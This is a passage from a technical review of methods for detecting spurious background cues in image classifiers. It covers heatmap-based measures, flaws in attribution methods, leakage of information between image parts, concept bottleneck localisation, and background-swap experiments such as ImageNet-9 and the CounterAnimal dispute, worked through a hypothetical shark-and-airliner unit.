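The shark covers 3.5 of the 16 positions, or 22% of the image, so a unit that was equally active everywhere would have 22% of its activity on the shark. The actual share is about three times that. In a close-up where the shark filled 70% of the image, a share of 70% would not show that the unit responds to the shark in particular.

The share can also hide a small, strong response elsewhere. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, therefore divide the average response outside a box around the object by the average inside it, and do the same with the maximum. In the shark example, the average is 0.48 outside the mask and 4 inside, a ratio of 0.12. If the 5 from the other positions all came from a watermark at one position, the ratio of the averages would still be 0.12, but the ratio of the maxima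 would be 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

Kang and colleagues apply these ratios to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches. They score each patch by how much the classifier's confidence falls when they delete it. Because they delete only one of 196 patches at a time, the method may underrate a cue such as blue water, which the remaining patches still show.

A high share means that the response is on the object, but it doesn't identify which property of the object causes it, since a fin's shape and colour occupy the same positions. Hinns and Martens (2024) give an example with backgrounds in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. They gave each handwritten digit class a different background colour, and a classifier trained on these images reached nearly 100% accuracy. They point out that heatmaps would probably highlight the background but could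 not reveal that the classifier relied on its colour.

A low share is a reason to suspect a confound, but a coarse grid can also produce a low share, because activation caused by a thin fin spills into the neighbouring water. A heatmap with a low share may still be correct, because the classifier may really have used the background. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns against grading heatmaps by how well they match the object. Its test images show circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, with the same mix of scenes for every shape, so the background cannot predict the class. Any importance that a heatmap gives to the background in these images is an error.

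### Asking people what a heatmap shows

Some datasets have no masks, and a mask of the whole object cannot separate a bird from the branch it is holding if the branch hides part of the bird. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used human judgements instead. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images, because the units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five units that contributed most to the class score, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs.

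For each pair of class and unit, five online workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, with heatmaps, and versions of the same images altered to activate it further. The workers decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as *core* for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as *spurious* if most chose one of the other answers. They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

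The altered images helped when a heatmap covered two things at once. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the alteration strengthened the wires. But the workers seem to have relied mainly on the heatmaps. In explaining their answers, they used "highlighted", the label for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", the label for the altered images, only 29 times.

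Singla and Feizi first told workers that a property was spurious if it could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of sight. Singla and Feizi changed the rule so that a property was core if it was part of the object's definition, which made limbs core. Neither rule separates the shape of a shark's fin from its colour, but the second suits a search for shared features better, because the fin is part of the shark even when the rest of the shark is enough to identify it.

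To check that the judgements held for more images, workers looked at the 65 images of each class that most activated each spurious unit, and compared the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. This supports the judgements, but 65 images are only about 5% of a class, so the check does not cover weaker activations.

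Some units were spurious for several classes. One unit, used for both titi monkeys and juncos (small birds), responded to tree branches. Workers judged another, unit 925, spurious for black swans, red-breasted mergansers and hippopotamuses, which all live in or around water. Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions this unit highlighted and tested a standard ResNet-50 on the altered images. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points for the swans, 3 for the mergansers and 28 for the hippopotamuses. A background shared by several classes can evidently matter much more for one than for the others.

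### How attribution heatmaps mislead

Singla and Feizi's heatmaps display a unit's activations directly. *Feature attribution* methods instead trace an activation or a class score back to individual pixels, assigning each pixel a number for its importance to that output. Testing these methods requires classifiers whose shortcuts are known in advance.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a spurious signal, using X-rays of hands and knees and images of dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the signal if it then moved more than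 85% of those images to the class trained with the signal. For comparison, they also trained classifiers that moved fewer than 10%.

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, attribution detected the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. It also highlighted signals that a classifier did not rely on. When they treated the signal as unknown and looked only at images without it, none of the methods could reliably distinguish classifiers that relied on the signal from those that did not. The weakness on blur matters for shared features because wildlife photographers often blur the background, so many animal classes could share the blur.

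Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a classifier. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Only concept vectors helped people who had been warned, and only when the shortcuts were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and offers a measure for comparing types of explanation on this task.

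Attribution may not even reflect what a classifier has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared. The first group of classifiers learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

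In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. If attribution reflected usefulness for the task, the watermark should have received much more importance in the first group. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the classifier, produced similar heatmaps.

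Clark and colleagues found much the same when they changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whatever the classifier had learned. The researchers also reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, which left the images looking the same. Some methods then gave the watermark less importance instead of more.

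Attribution still has some value despite these results. Clark and colleagues ignored whether importance counted for or against a class, which could hide a real difference between the groups. To detect the animal, a classifier may also have to process a watermark over it, even if the watermark is unrelated to the class. Still, the results are a serious problem for the shark example. A pale fin against dark water has sharp edges, so attribution could highlight the fin even if the unit responded to the water.

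Training seems to affect attribution in some settings. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) used synthetic images of traffic signs so that they could switch the correlation between sign and background on and off and control camera variation separately. Such control is hard to achieve with photographs of sharks. They measured when and by how much the background gains importance as the training images change.

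### Information from elsewhere in the image

Using a unit's own activations as a heatmap avoids the problems of attribution, but it assumes that the activation at each position describes that part of the image. In the late layers of most classifiers, each position receives information from a large area of the image, and in a vision transformer it can receive information from the whole image. A unit might therefore be active at the position of a shark's fin because of water elsewhere in the image.

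Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this effect between the parts of an object. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected with it, as "the crown" does for a monarch. They averaged a network's activations over the patches that cover one part, such as a bird's head, and trained a linear classifier to predict attributes of all the parts from that average. For each part, they then calculated:

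part specificity = precision using the matching part − average precision using the other parts

A value near zero means that the head predicts the wing's colour almost as well as the wing does. This could simply be because birds with dark heads often have dark wings. To account for this, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the measurement with each part isolated from the start, so that its patches could exchange information only with one another.

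| Network | Birds, whole image processed | Birds, parts isolated | Faces, whole image processed | Faces, parts isolated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. Isolating the parts roughly doubled or tripled specificity for birds and raised it much more for faces, where attributes such as "has hat" and "is smiling" are largely unrelated. Leakage between parts most likely explains most of the difference, though some of it may arise because isolated parts rarely appear in training images.

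The same problem appeared in chest X-rays. With a network specialised for such images, the part that most strongly predicted a condition overlapped the radiologists' markings in 53% of cases. Isolating the parts raised this to 62%. Aniraj and colleagues then trained a two-stage network that first finds the parts and then processes each one separately. It reached 76%, compared with 58% for a single-stage version, but needed about twice as much computation. When the boundaries between parts let a little information through, the figure was only 28%.

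### Bird attributes read from the wrong part

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first predicts named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then uses them to predict the class. People can inspect its attribute scores, so it matters whether the score for "curved beak" depends on the beak. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using photographs of 200 bird species.

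The first step was to limit how much of the image each position could depend on. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a position can draw on most or all of the image, and a simple classifier identified the species from the attribute scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Classifiers given people's attribute labels for each photograph reached about 37%. The ordinary network's scores therefore contained much information about the species that did not come from a local patch, although swapping the network may have changed other things too.

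With 33-pixel patches, an attribute score can be traced exactly to the patch that produced it, which removes the problem of metonymy. Many scores still came from the wrong part of the bird. The strongest response was near the correct part in 80% of cases for head attributes but only 18% for body attributes. Blurring the part that an attribute describes lowered the score by 0.755 for the head and 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

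Saralajew and colleagues trace this to the training labels. The standard labels are the same for every photograph of a species, even when the wing or tail is out of view, and they agree with people's labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The head is a good guide to the species, so a detector for a wing attribute can succeed by using the head. Training on labels for individual photographs made the results more even, with 59% of head attributes and 46% of body attributes in the right place, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

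Another popular design, the concept embedding model, passes extra information to the final prediction alongside the attribute scores. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the attribute scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person watching the scores to easily notice that anything was missing.

A concept vector for "fin" can likewise become a detector of sharks in general if its positive examples are simply photographs of sharks.

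### Training with marked regions

One response to these findings is to mark where each concept appears in the training images. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for a concept bottleneck model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* and added three goals to the usual training goals: activations inside a marked region should match the right concept, the concept should be inactive outside the region, and disturbing the region should lower the concept's score more than disturbing other parts of the object does.

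Yan and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the heatmap's peak touched the marked region. Their model succeeded in 83 to 99.9% of cases, depending on the dataset, and beat the best of twelve earlier models by 9 to 42 percentage points. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, it still succeeded in 68 to 99.8% of cases. The test is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of the image, and they acknowledge that a stricter test would give lower figures.

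Their results also show that two models can have equally good localisation scores but depend on the marked regions to quite different degrees. Leaving out the third goal changed the localisation score by about one point at most, but it had a large effect on how far the concept's score fell when they removed the marked regions. The average fall ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across datasets with the third goal, and from 0.10 to 0.84 without it.

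*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a test of whether training of this kind changes a classifier's behaviour or only makes its explanations look plausible. The test images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The shortcut is a coloured patch, the background or a tint over the whole image. It matches the class in up to 95% of the training images and is random in one of the test sets. The tint is especially hard for heatmaps to show because it has no location.

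Region training is useful for building a new classifier, but it does not help much with studying an existing one, because retraining would change its units.

### Counting which replaced segments change a prediction

Hinns and Martens suggest testing an existing classifier by editing regions of its input images. A separate program divides each image into named segments, such as "river" or "person". They blur, recolour or replace one segment at a time and record whether the predicted class changes. A *counterfactual frequency table* lists how often the class changed for each segment name.

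One test of this method used a classifier of human actions whose training photographs of climbing all showed rock walls. The classifier scored 99% on the training images but only 21% on test images with other surroundings. Rock accounted for 46% of the changes in prediction for climbing, followed by trees at 12%. Replacing the water with grass in photographs of rowing boats changed an ImageNet classifier's prediction about 70% of the time.

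The way of counting matters a great deal. In another test, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horses in a set of horses and zebras and trained a classifier on it:

| Edited segment | Prediction changed, as a share of all images | Prediction changed, as a share of images with the segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |
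| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |

Trees and grass rank highest in the first column mainly because they appear in so many photographs. The watermark ranks first in the second column, just ahead of banners, which nobody had planted. The 46% for rock is also a raw count, and it may overstate how much the classifier depended on rock, because rock appears in most of the climbing photographs.

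The program that replaced water with grass sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boats or added text to the picture, and either could change a prediction. To study a unit instead of a whole classifier, a researcher could measure how much the unit's activation changes after each edit. This would also detect effects too small to change the predicted class.

### Choosing the next experiment

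A heatmap is mainly useful for choosing which property to change first. If the shark and airliner unit is active mostly over water and sky, the obvious first experiment is to replace the background. If it is active at one spot outside the object, erasing that spot is a simpler and more specific test than replacing the whole background. Activation spread evenly over the picture suggests that the unit responds to colour, lighting or blur, which can be tested by changing the entire image. If the unit is active over the fins of sharks but over the sky around airliners, it may be polysemantic, and each class needs its own test.

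Activation over the fins in both classes is the most promising sign of a shared feature, so it is also the pattern most likely to make researchers stop investigating too early. Changing the fins' colour and shape separately would show which of the two matters. The background still needs to be replaced, even though the heatmap gives no reason to suspect it. If activation over a fin falls when only the water has changed, the unit was responding to the water.

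## Changing the background while keeping the object

To find out whether the shark and airliner unit responds to water, a researcher can cut a shark out of its photograph, paste it onto a hillside and see whether the activation falls. But cutting and pasting also adds sharp edges, mismatched lighting and scraps of the old scene, any of which could lower the activation. The researcher therefore needs comparison images with the same flaws.

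### ImageNet-9 and the same-class baseline

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built an early set of images for this purpose. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), called the result ImageNet-9, and made seven altered versions of it:

| Version | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
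| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of the surrounding scene | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From an image of the next class on the list |

Networks trained on the background-only versions classified ordinary photographs with roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. Backgrounds evidently contain a lot of information about the class, but an ordinary classifier might still ignore it. To check this, Xiao and colleagues measured what they call the background gap:

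background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges and traces of the original scene, so the main difference between them is whether the background matches the class. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other only on the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
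| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

For the network trained on 1,000 classes, accuracy was 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original images. It fell by 13.9 points even when the new background came from the same class. Some of that loss may reflect real changes of scene, since dogs, for example, appear both on sofas and on lawns, but much of it probably comes from the pasting. The remaining 6.0 points measure the effect of an unsuitable background. Comparing only the original images with Mixed-Rand would make that effect look more than three times as large.

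Xiao and colleagues also report that one network needed the original background to classify about 35% of images correctly, but this estimate comes from comparing original images with Mixed-Rand, so it includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of objects, found at least one that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background did this for 52% of non-insect objects. These are worst cases from a large search, so the background gap is a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

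Training a network on Mixed-Rand images nearly closed the gap but somewhat lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. This suggests that networks depend on backgrounds because backgrounds predict the class in training, rather than because networks cannot recognise the objects alone.

### Adding noise instead of cutting

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided pasting altogether. They collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with masks for each object and for attributes such as wheels and wings. They then added random noise to the object or to the background and compared the damage:

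relative foreground sensitivity = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) ÷ (2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the two accuracies. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, *m* is 0.7 and the sensitivity is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The division allows comparison between networks that withstand noise well and networks that do not.

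Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background on average, but ships and birds were often exceptions. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the water and coasts behind ships, and the branches and feeders near birds. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) applied Singla and Feizi's noise test to a unit that responded to the background of loggerhead turtles, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on the turtles fell from 97% to 23%.

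ResNets trained to resist misleading changes, like the one Singla and Feizi used, had the lowest foreground sensitivity of the groups Moayeri and colleagues tested. An ordinary network might therefore have had fewer spurious units than theirs. The heatmaps did not reveal the difference in sensitivity, because they overlapped the objects about equally well in all the groups.

Adding the same noise to every pixel disturbs a large background more in total than a small object, but Moayeri and colleagues found almost the same trends when they repeated the experiment with equal total noise. A bigger problem for the shark and airliner unit is that random noise leaves a blue background blue on average, because it raises some pixel values and lowers others. A unit that detects large areas of blue might hardly react.

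### How to make a background swap

Replacing the background completely removes the blue as well. The procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a mask of the object.
2. Fill the hole that the object leaves, if the original scene will also serve as a background.
3. Choose new backgrounds.
4. Paste the object onto each of them at its original size and position.
5. Look through the results, discard the failures and record the unit's activation for the rest.

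Some datasets come with hand-drawn masks. For those that don't, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a low-effort alternative called AutoBackSwap. A person marks which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the object in each of a few hundred photographs. A small network trained on these examples then marks the rest of the dataset.

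The main test of AutoBackSwap, a method for training classifiers, used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water. The training images showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. After ordinary training, the classifier correctly classified 33% of birds in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 92% after training with AutoBackSwap, which used 287 marked images.

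Roder and Schweighofer also tried deliberately inaccurate masks. Masks that were too large did little harm to training, while those that were too small did a lot. Both errors matter when testing a unit, though. A mask that is too large includes a rim of blue water around the shark, which could keep the activation high and make the unit look like a fin detector. A mask that is too small may cut off the tips of the fins and have the opposite effect. Repeating the test with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller mask would show whether the result depends on where the mask's boundary falls.

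Filling the hole left by a removed object can put back a cue to what was there. Xiao and colleagues copied strips of the surrounding scene rather than use a program that invents the missing part, because such a program may have learned what usually goes there and could fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Roder and Schweighofer used such a program, which improved accuracy on the worst combination by only about two points over simple fills such as the image's average colour. But crude fills can be less of a problem in training than in a test of one unit, because a shark-shaped patch of average colour still has the outline of fins.

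There are several kinds of new background to choose from:

| New background | Useful because | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real scenes | They have natural detail | They may contain the concept being tested |
| Patchwork of real scenes | One image covers many textures | The joins add edges that photographs lack |
| Generated scenes | Any scene is available on request | The program may add unwanted objects |
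| Noise | It contains no objects | It looks unlike any photograph |
| Plain colour | It leaves only the object | The colour may itself affect the unit |

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three backgrounds: plain black, plain white, and noise made mostly of broad, soft patches with little fine grain. Using both black and white is sensible because a difference in activation between them can only come from the background or its contrast with the object. A plain blue background would also be informative for the shark and airliner unit, because if activation is high on blue and low on black and white, colour is the likely cause.

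### Removing the object and keeping the scene

Swapping the background tests whether the unit still responds without the original scene, but not whether the scene alone would be enough to activate it. Testing that requires removing the shark, filling the hole and measuring the activation for the empty water. The invented activations below show why both tests are needed.

| What the unit responds to | Shark in water | Shark on hillside | Water alone | Hillside alone | Object effect | Background effect |
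| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly fins | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Mostly water | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Either one | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only both together | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The object effect in the top row is the average of 10 − 2 and 9 − 1, and the background effect is the average of 10 − 9 and 2 − 1. A unit that responds to either fins or water looks like a fin detector in the background swap alone, because its activation only falls from 10 to 9. Its activation of 9 for empty water distinguishes it from a fin detector. A unit that needs both fins and water would look like a water detector in the background swap and a fin detector in the reverse test.

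The units in the two bottom rows also have the same object effect and the same background effect, but they behave quite differently, so all four activations are worth reporting as well as the averages.

The region left after removing an object can reveal what the object was. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so it had no real backgrounds to learn from. It still scored about 23% on the background-only images, about twice the chance level, which they attribute to the size of the rectangle where the object had been. A black silhouette reveals even more because it preserves the outline. One control is to fill a region of the same size and shape in photographs of empty water. If the activation is higher where a shark used to be, some trace of the shark probably remains.

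### Concept vectors on ten types of background

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) applied background swaps to concept vectors on a large scale. They used 20 concepts from the image collection Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNet, including tiger sharks and airliners. They tested seven networks: five classifiers and two object detectors, which also locate objects in the image.

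They trained each concept vector to separate positions on the object from positions elsewhere, so that it could produce a mask for a new image. They then compared this mask with the true one using an overlap score, known as intersection over union:

overlap score = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one mask

If the true mask covers 100 pixels, the predicted mask covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. The average for late layers was 0.45. A score can fall because the vector misses part of the object or responds to something in the background, and the score alone does not show which.

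The new backgrounds came from Places205, a collection of scene photographs. Schwalbe and colleagues sorted them into ten types: architecture, indoors, water, machinery, open land, forest, gardens, fields, snow and roads. For each concept, they compared the overlap score on one type with the score on a mixture of all ten. The table gives the rounded percentage change for some concepts and types, and the average over all 50 ImageNet concepts.

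| Concept | Water | Indoors | Machinery | Roads | Original background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger shark | +3 | −6 | −17 | −2 | +19 |
| Airliner | +6 | −6 | −17 | −2 | +2 |
| Red fox | +4 | −10 | −15 | −1 | +8 |
| Siamese cat | −1 | +2 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Street sign | +9 | −13 | −20 | −10 | −6 |
| Average of 50 concepts | +3 | −8 | −15 | −3 | +3 |

Almost every concept did badly against machinery, perhaps because engine rooms are full of edges and texture, so the shark's 17% fall is little evidence of a confound specific to sharks. Subtracting the average change for other concepts on the same background avoids mistaking a background that is hard for everything for a confound. After this correction, the shark falls by only 2% more than average on machinery, and the Siamese cat does 10% better indoors than the average concept.

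The correction also weakens Schwalbe and colleagues' warning that concept vectors may fail to detect foxes on roads, which would matter for self-driving cars. The fox's score fell by only 1% on roads, less than the average of 3%, and by 2% with another way of making the vectors. These are averages over seven networks, so a single network might do worse. The score for street signs fell much more, but road scenes may already contain street signs, and a vector is penalised for correctly detecting them. Schwalbe and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any background for which a separate classifier included the concept in its top five predictions. They do not think such errors fully explain the drop.

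Water backgrounds helped tiger sharks no more than they helped the average concept. This only weakly supports the shape explanation, because the water scenes were places such as coasts, creeks, docks and ponds, mostly seen from above the surface. None of them resembled the open blue water around most photographed sharks, and none of the ten background types consisted of sky. The sharks' 19% gain on the original background is more suspicious, as only two of the 50 concepts gained more. Part of that gain could come from the absence of pasting, because there was no same-type baseline like Mixed-Same. Airliners gained only 2%, so avoiding pasting does not seem to produce a 19% gain for every concept. However, with the other way of making the vectors, airliners gained 15% and sharks 20%, so the contrast between the two is uncertain.

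### Bias from the examples and bias from the network

A concept vector can depend on the background for two reasons. If all the example photographs show sharks in blue water, the vector may include blue water even though the network represents sharks and water separately. Or the network may mix the two in a way that no vector can separate.

To distinguish these cases, Schwalbe and colleagues paste the example objects onto random backgrounds, train a new vector on the resulting images and repeat the test. If the new vector finds sharks equally well on all backgrounds, the original examples caused the problem. If it still does worse without water, the network itself may be biased, or the new background may make every concept harder to find, so the comparison with other concepts is needed here as well.

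They tried three kinds of background for retraining:

- single scenes from Places205;
- patchworks, made by choosing eight random points and giving each point the part of the image nearest to it, filled with a piece of some scene;
- scenes from an image generator, such as deserts, jungles, oceans and outer space.

All three improved the overlap score on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. The retrained vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the ordinary ones. Patchworks were not clearly better than single scenes, and one random background per example was enough. Retraining helped greatly with cows, dogs and dining tables, which suggests that the example photographs had caused much of the bias for those concepts.

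A single unit is not defined by example photographs, so if it responds to water, that response comes from the network rather than from the choice of examples. Retraining a vector for "fin" on images with random backgrounds can still provide a useful comparison. If the retrained vector does not respond to water in the same layer, the network represents fins separately from water, even if the unit under study does not.

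### Natural photographs and the CounterAnimal dispute

Photographs of animals in unusual places have no cut edges or mismatched lighting. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set for CLIP built from such photographs. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of ice bear", without further training.

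They collected photographs of ImageNet animals from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one version of CLIP on each combination of animal and background. If accuracy for an animal differed by more than five points between backgrounds, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group. This left 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The following results are for the version of CLIP that they used to choose the groups:

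| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the classifiers rely on the background. Some of the drop must come from the way they chose the groups, since picking the best and worst of several backgrounds produces a difference even if the background has no effect. The version of CLIP used for the selection had the largest drop, 30 points. But the other 20 versions also dropped by 9 to 24 points, so chance can't explain all of it. Classifiers trained on ImageNet dropped less. This might mean that they rely less on these backgrounds, or just that photographs chosen for being hard for CLIP are less hard for other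 networks.

A bigger problem is that the animals differ between the groups as well as the backgrounds. A flamingo in the sky is flying, with its wings spread, while a flamingo in water is usually standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, made this objection and tried to measure how many errors the background causes. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the patches of an image into seven groups that CLIP represents similarly.
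2. Hide each group from CLIP in turn and measure how much the match with the predicted class falls.
3. Make a heatmap from these falls, and call an error *background-driven* if the heatmap overlaps mainly with the background.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. Background-driven errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. About 60% of the errors in CounterAnimal were confusions between animals that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

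This calculation probably underestimates the role of the background. It counts only errors in which a misleading background led to the wrong class, but an error can also occur because a helpful background is missing. Suppose CLIP can classify an ice bear with high confidence only when there is snow in the image. If it misclassifies a bear on grass, the heatmap will highlight the bear, and the error will not count as background-driven.

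*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) gets around this problem by replacing the backgrounds in both groups with grey and cropping the images to the animal. Neither group then has snow, so the gap should disappear if missing snow caused it. For two of the stronger versions of CLIP, the gap stayed at around 10% and 6%, almost the same as before. For these versions at least, something about the animals themselves makes the hard group harder. Pose is a good candidate, because *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models are less robust than other ImageNet models to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about equally robust to unusual backgrounds. The benchmark *SwordBench* (2026) still describes CounterAnimal's gap as a sign that CLIP relies on backgrounds.

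### Controlled variants of the same photograph

Agarwal and colleagues then built a test set in which the same object appears on different backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room. On the resulting 33,000 images, the accuracy of a common version of CLIP fell by an average of 24 points. It fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live beside streams), but hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. Errors caused by the background made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 6.7% in CounterAnimal.

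So backgrounds do affect CLIP, even if CounterAnimal is a poor way to show it. But the 24-point loss may overstate their effect, because Agarwal and colleagues compared edited images with untouched ones, and an editing model can alter the object while it replaces the scene. The supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), reports that 41 people gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, but people may miss small changes in texture that affect a classifier. A better baseline would be images in which the same model had replaced the background with a new one of the original type.

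The supplement also lists the most common predictions for each background. Railway tracks led CLIP to predict "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", and skies led it to predict "vulture" and "airship". Since every object appeared on every background, these differences must come from the backgrounds or from the way the editing model edited them.

Agarwal and colleagues went on to change the objects' size, viewpoint and orientation in these images. The results for the same version of CLIP show that some changes made CLIP much less accurate without making it rely more on the background:

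| Images | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background, mirrored | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy but hardly changed the share of background-driven errors. Shrinking the object also halved accuracy, and it doubled that share. The other 17 versions of CLIP also did much worse with smaller objects, with accuracy ranging from 22 to 39%. These results are a strong reason to keep size and viewpoint fixed in a background swap. If a researcher shrinks a shark to fit a new scene and the activation falls, the change in size could be the cause.

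### Controlling for flaws in pasted images

The shark and airliner unit can be tested with its own version of Mixed-Same. A researcher can paste the shark onto a different photograph of open water and then onto a hillside, and treat the difference between the unit's two activations as the background effect. Both images have cut edges, so the effect of the edges should largely cancel out, though it may not cancel completely because a grey shark stands out more against some backgrounds than others. Softening the outline and repeating the test would show how much the edges matter.

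Lighting is harder to control because the same-type baseline does not remove it. A shark pasted into other underwater scenes will look roughly right, but on a sunny hillside it has the wrong shading and casts no shadow. A fall in activation caused by the lighting could then be mistaken for an effect of the background. One remedy is to use many hillsides, some bright and some overcast, and check whether activation falls more when the lighting matches the shark less well. Adjusting the shark's brightness to match each scene would look better, but it would also change the object that the swap is meant to preserve. The pasted shark may also keep a blue tint from the water, which could keep a unit that responds to blue active.

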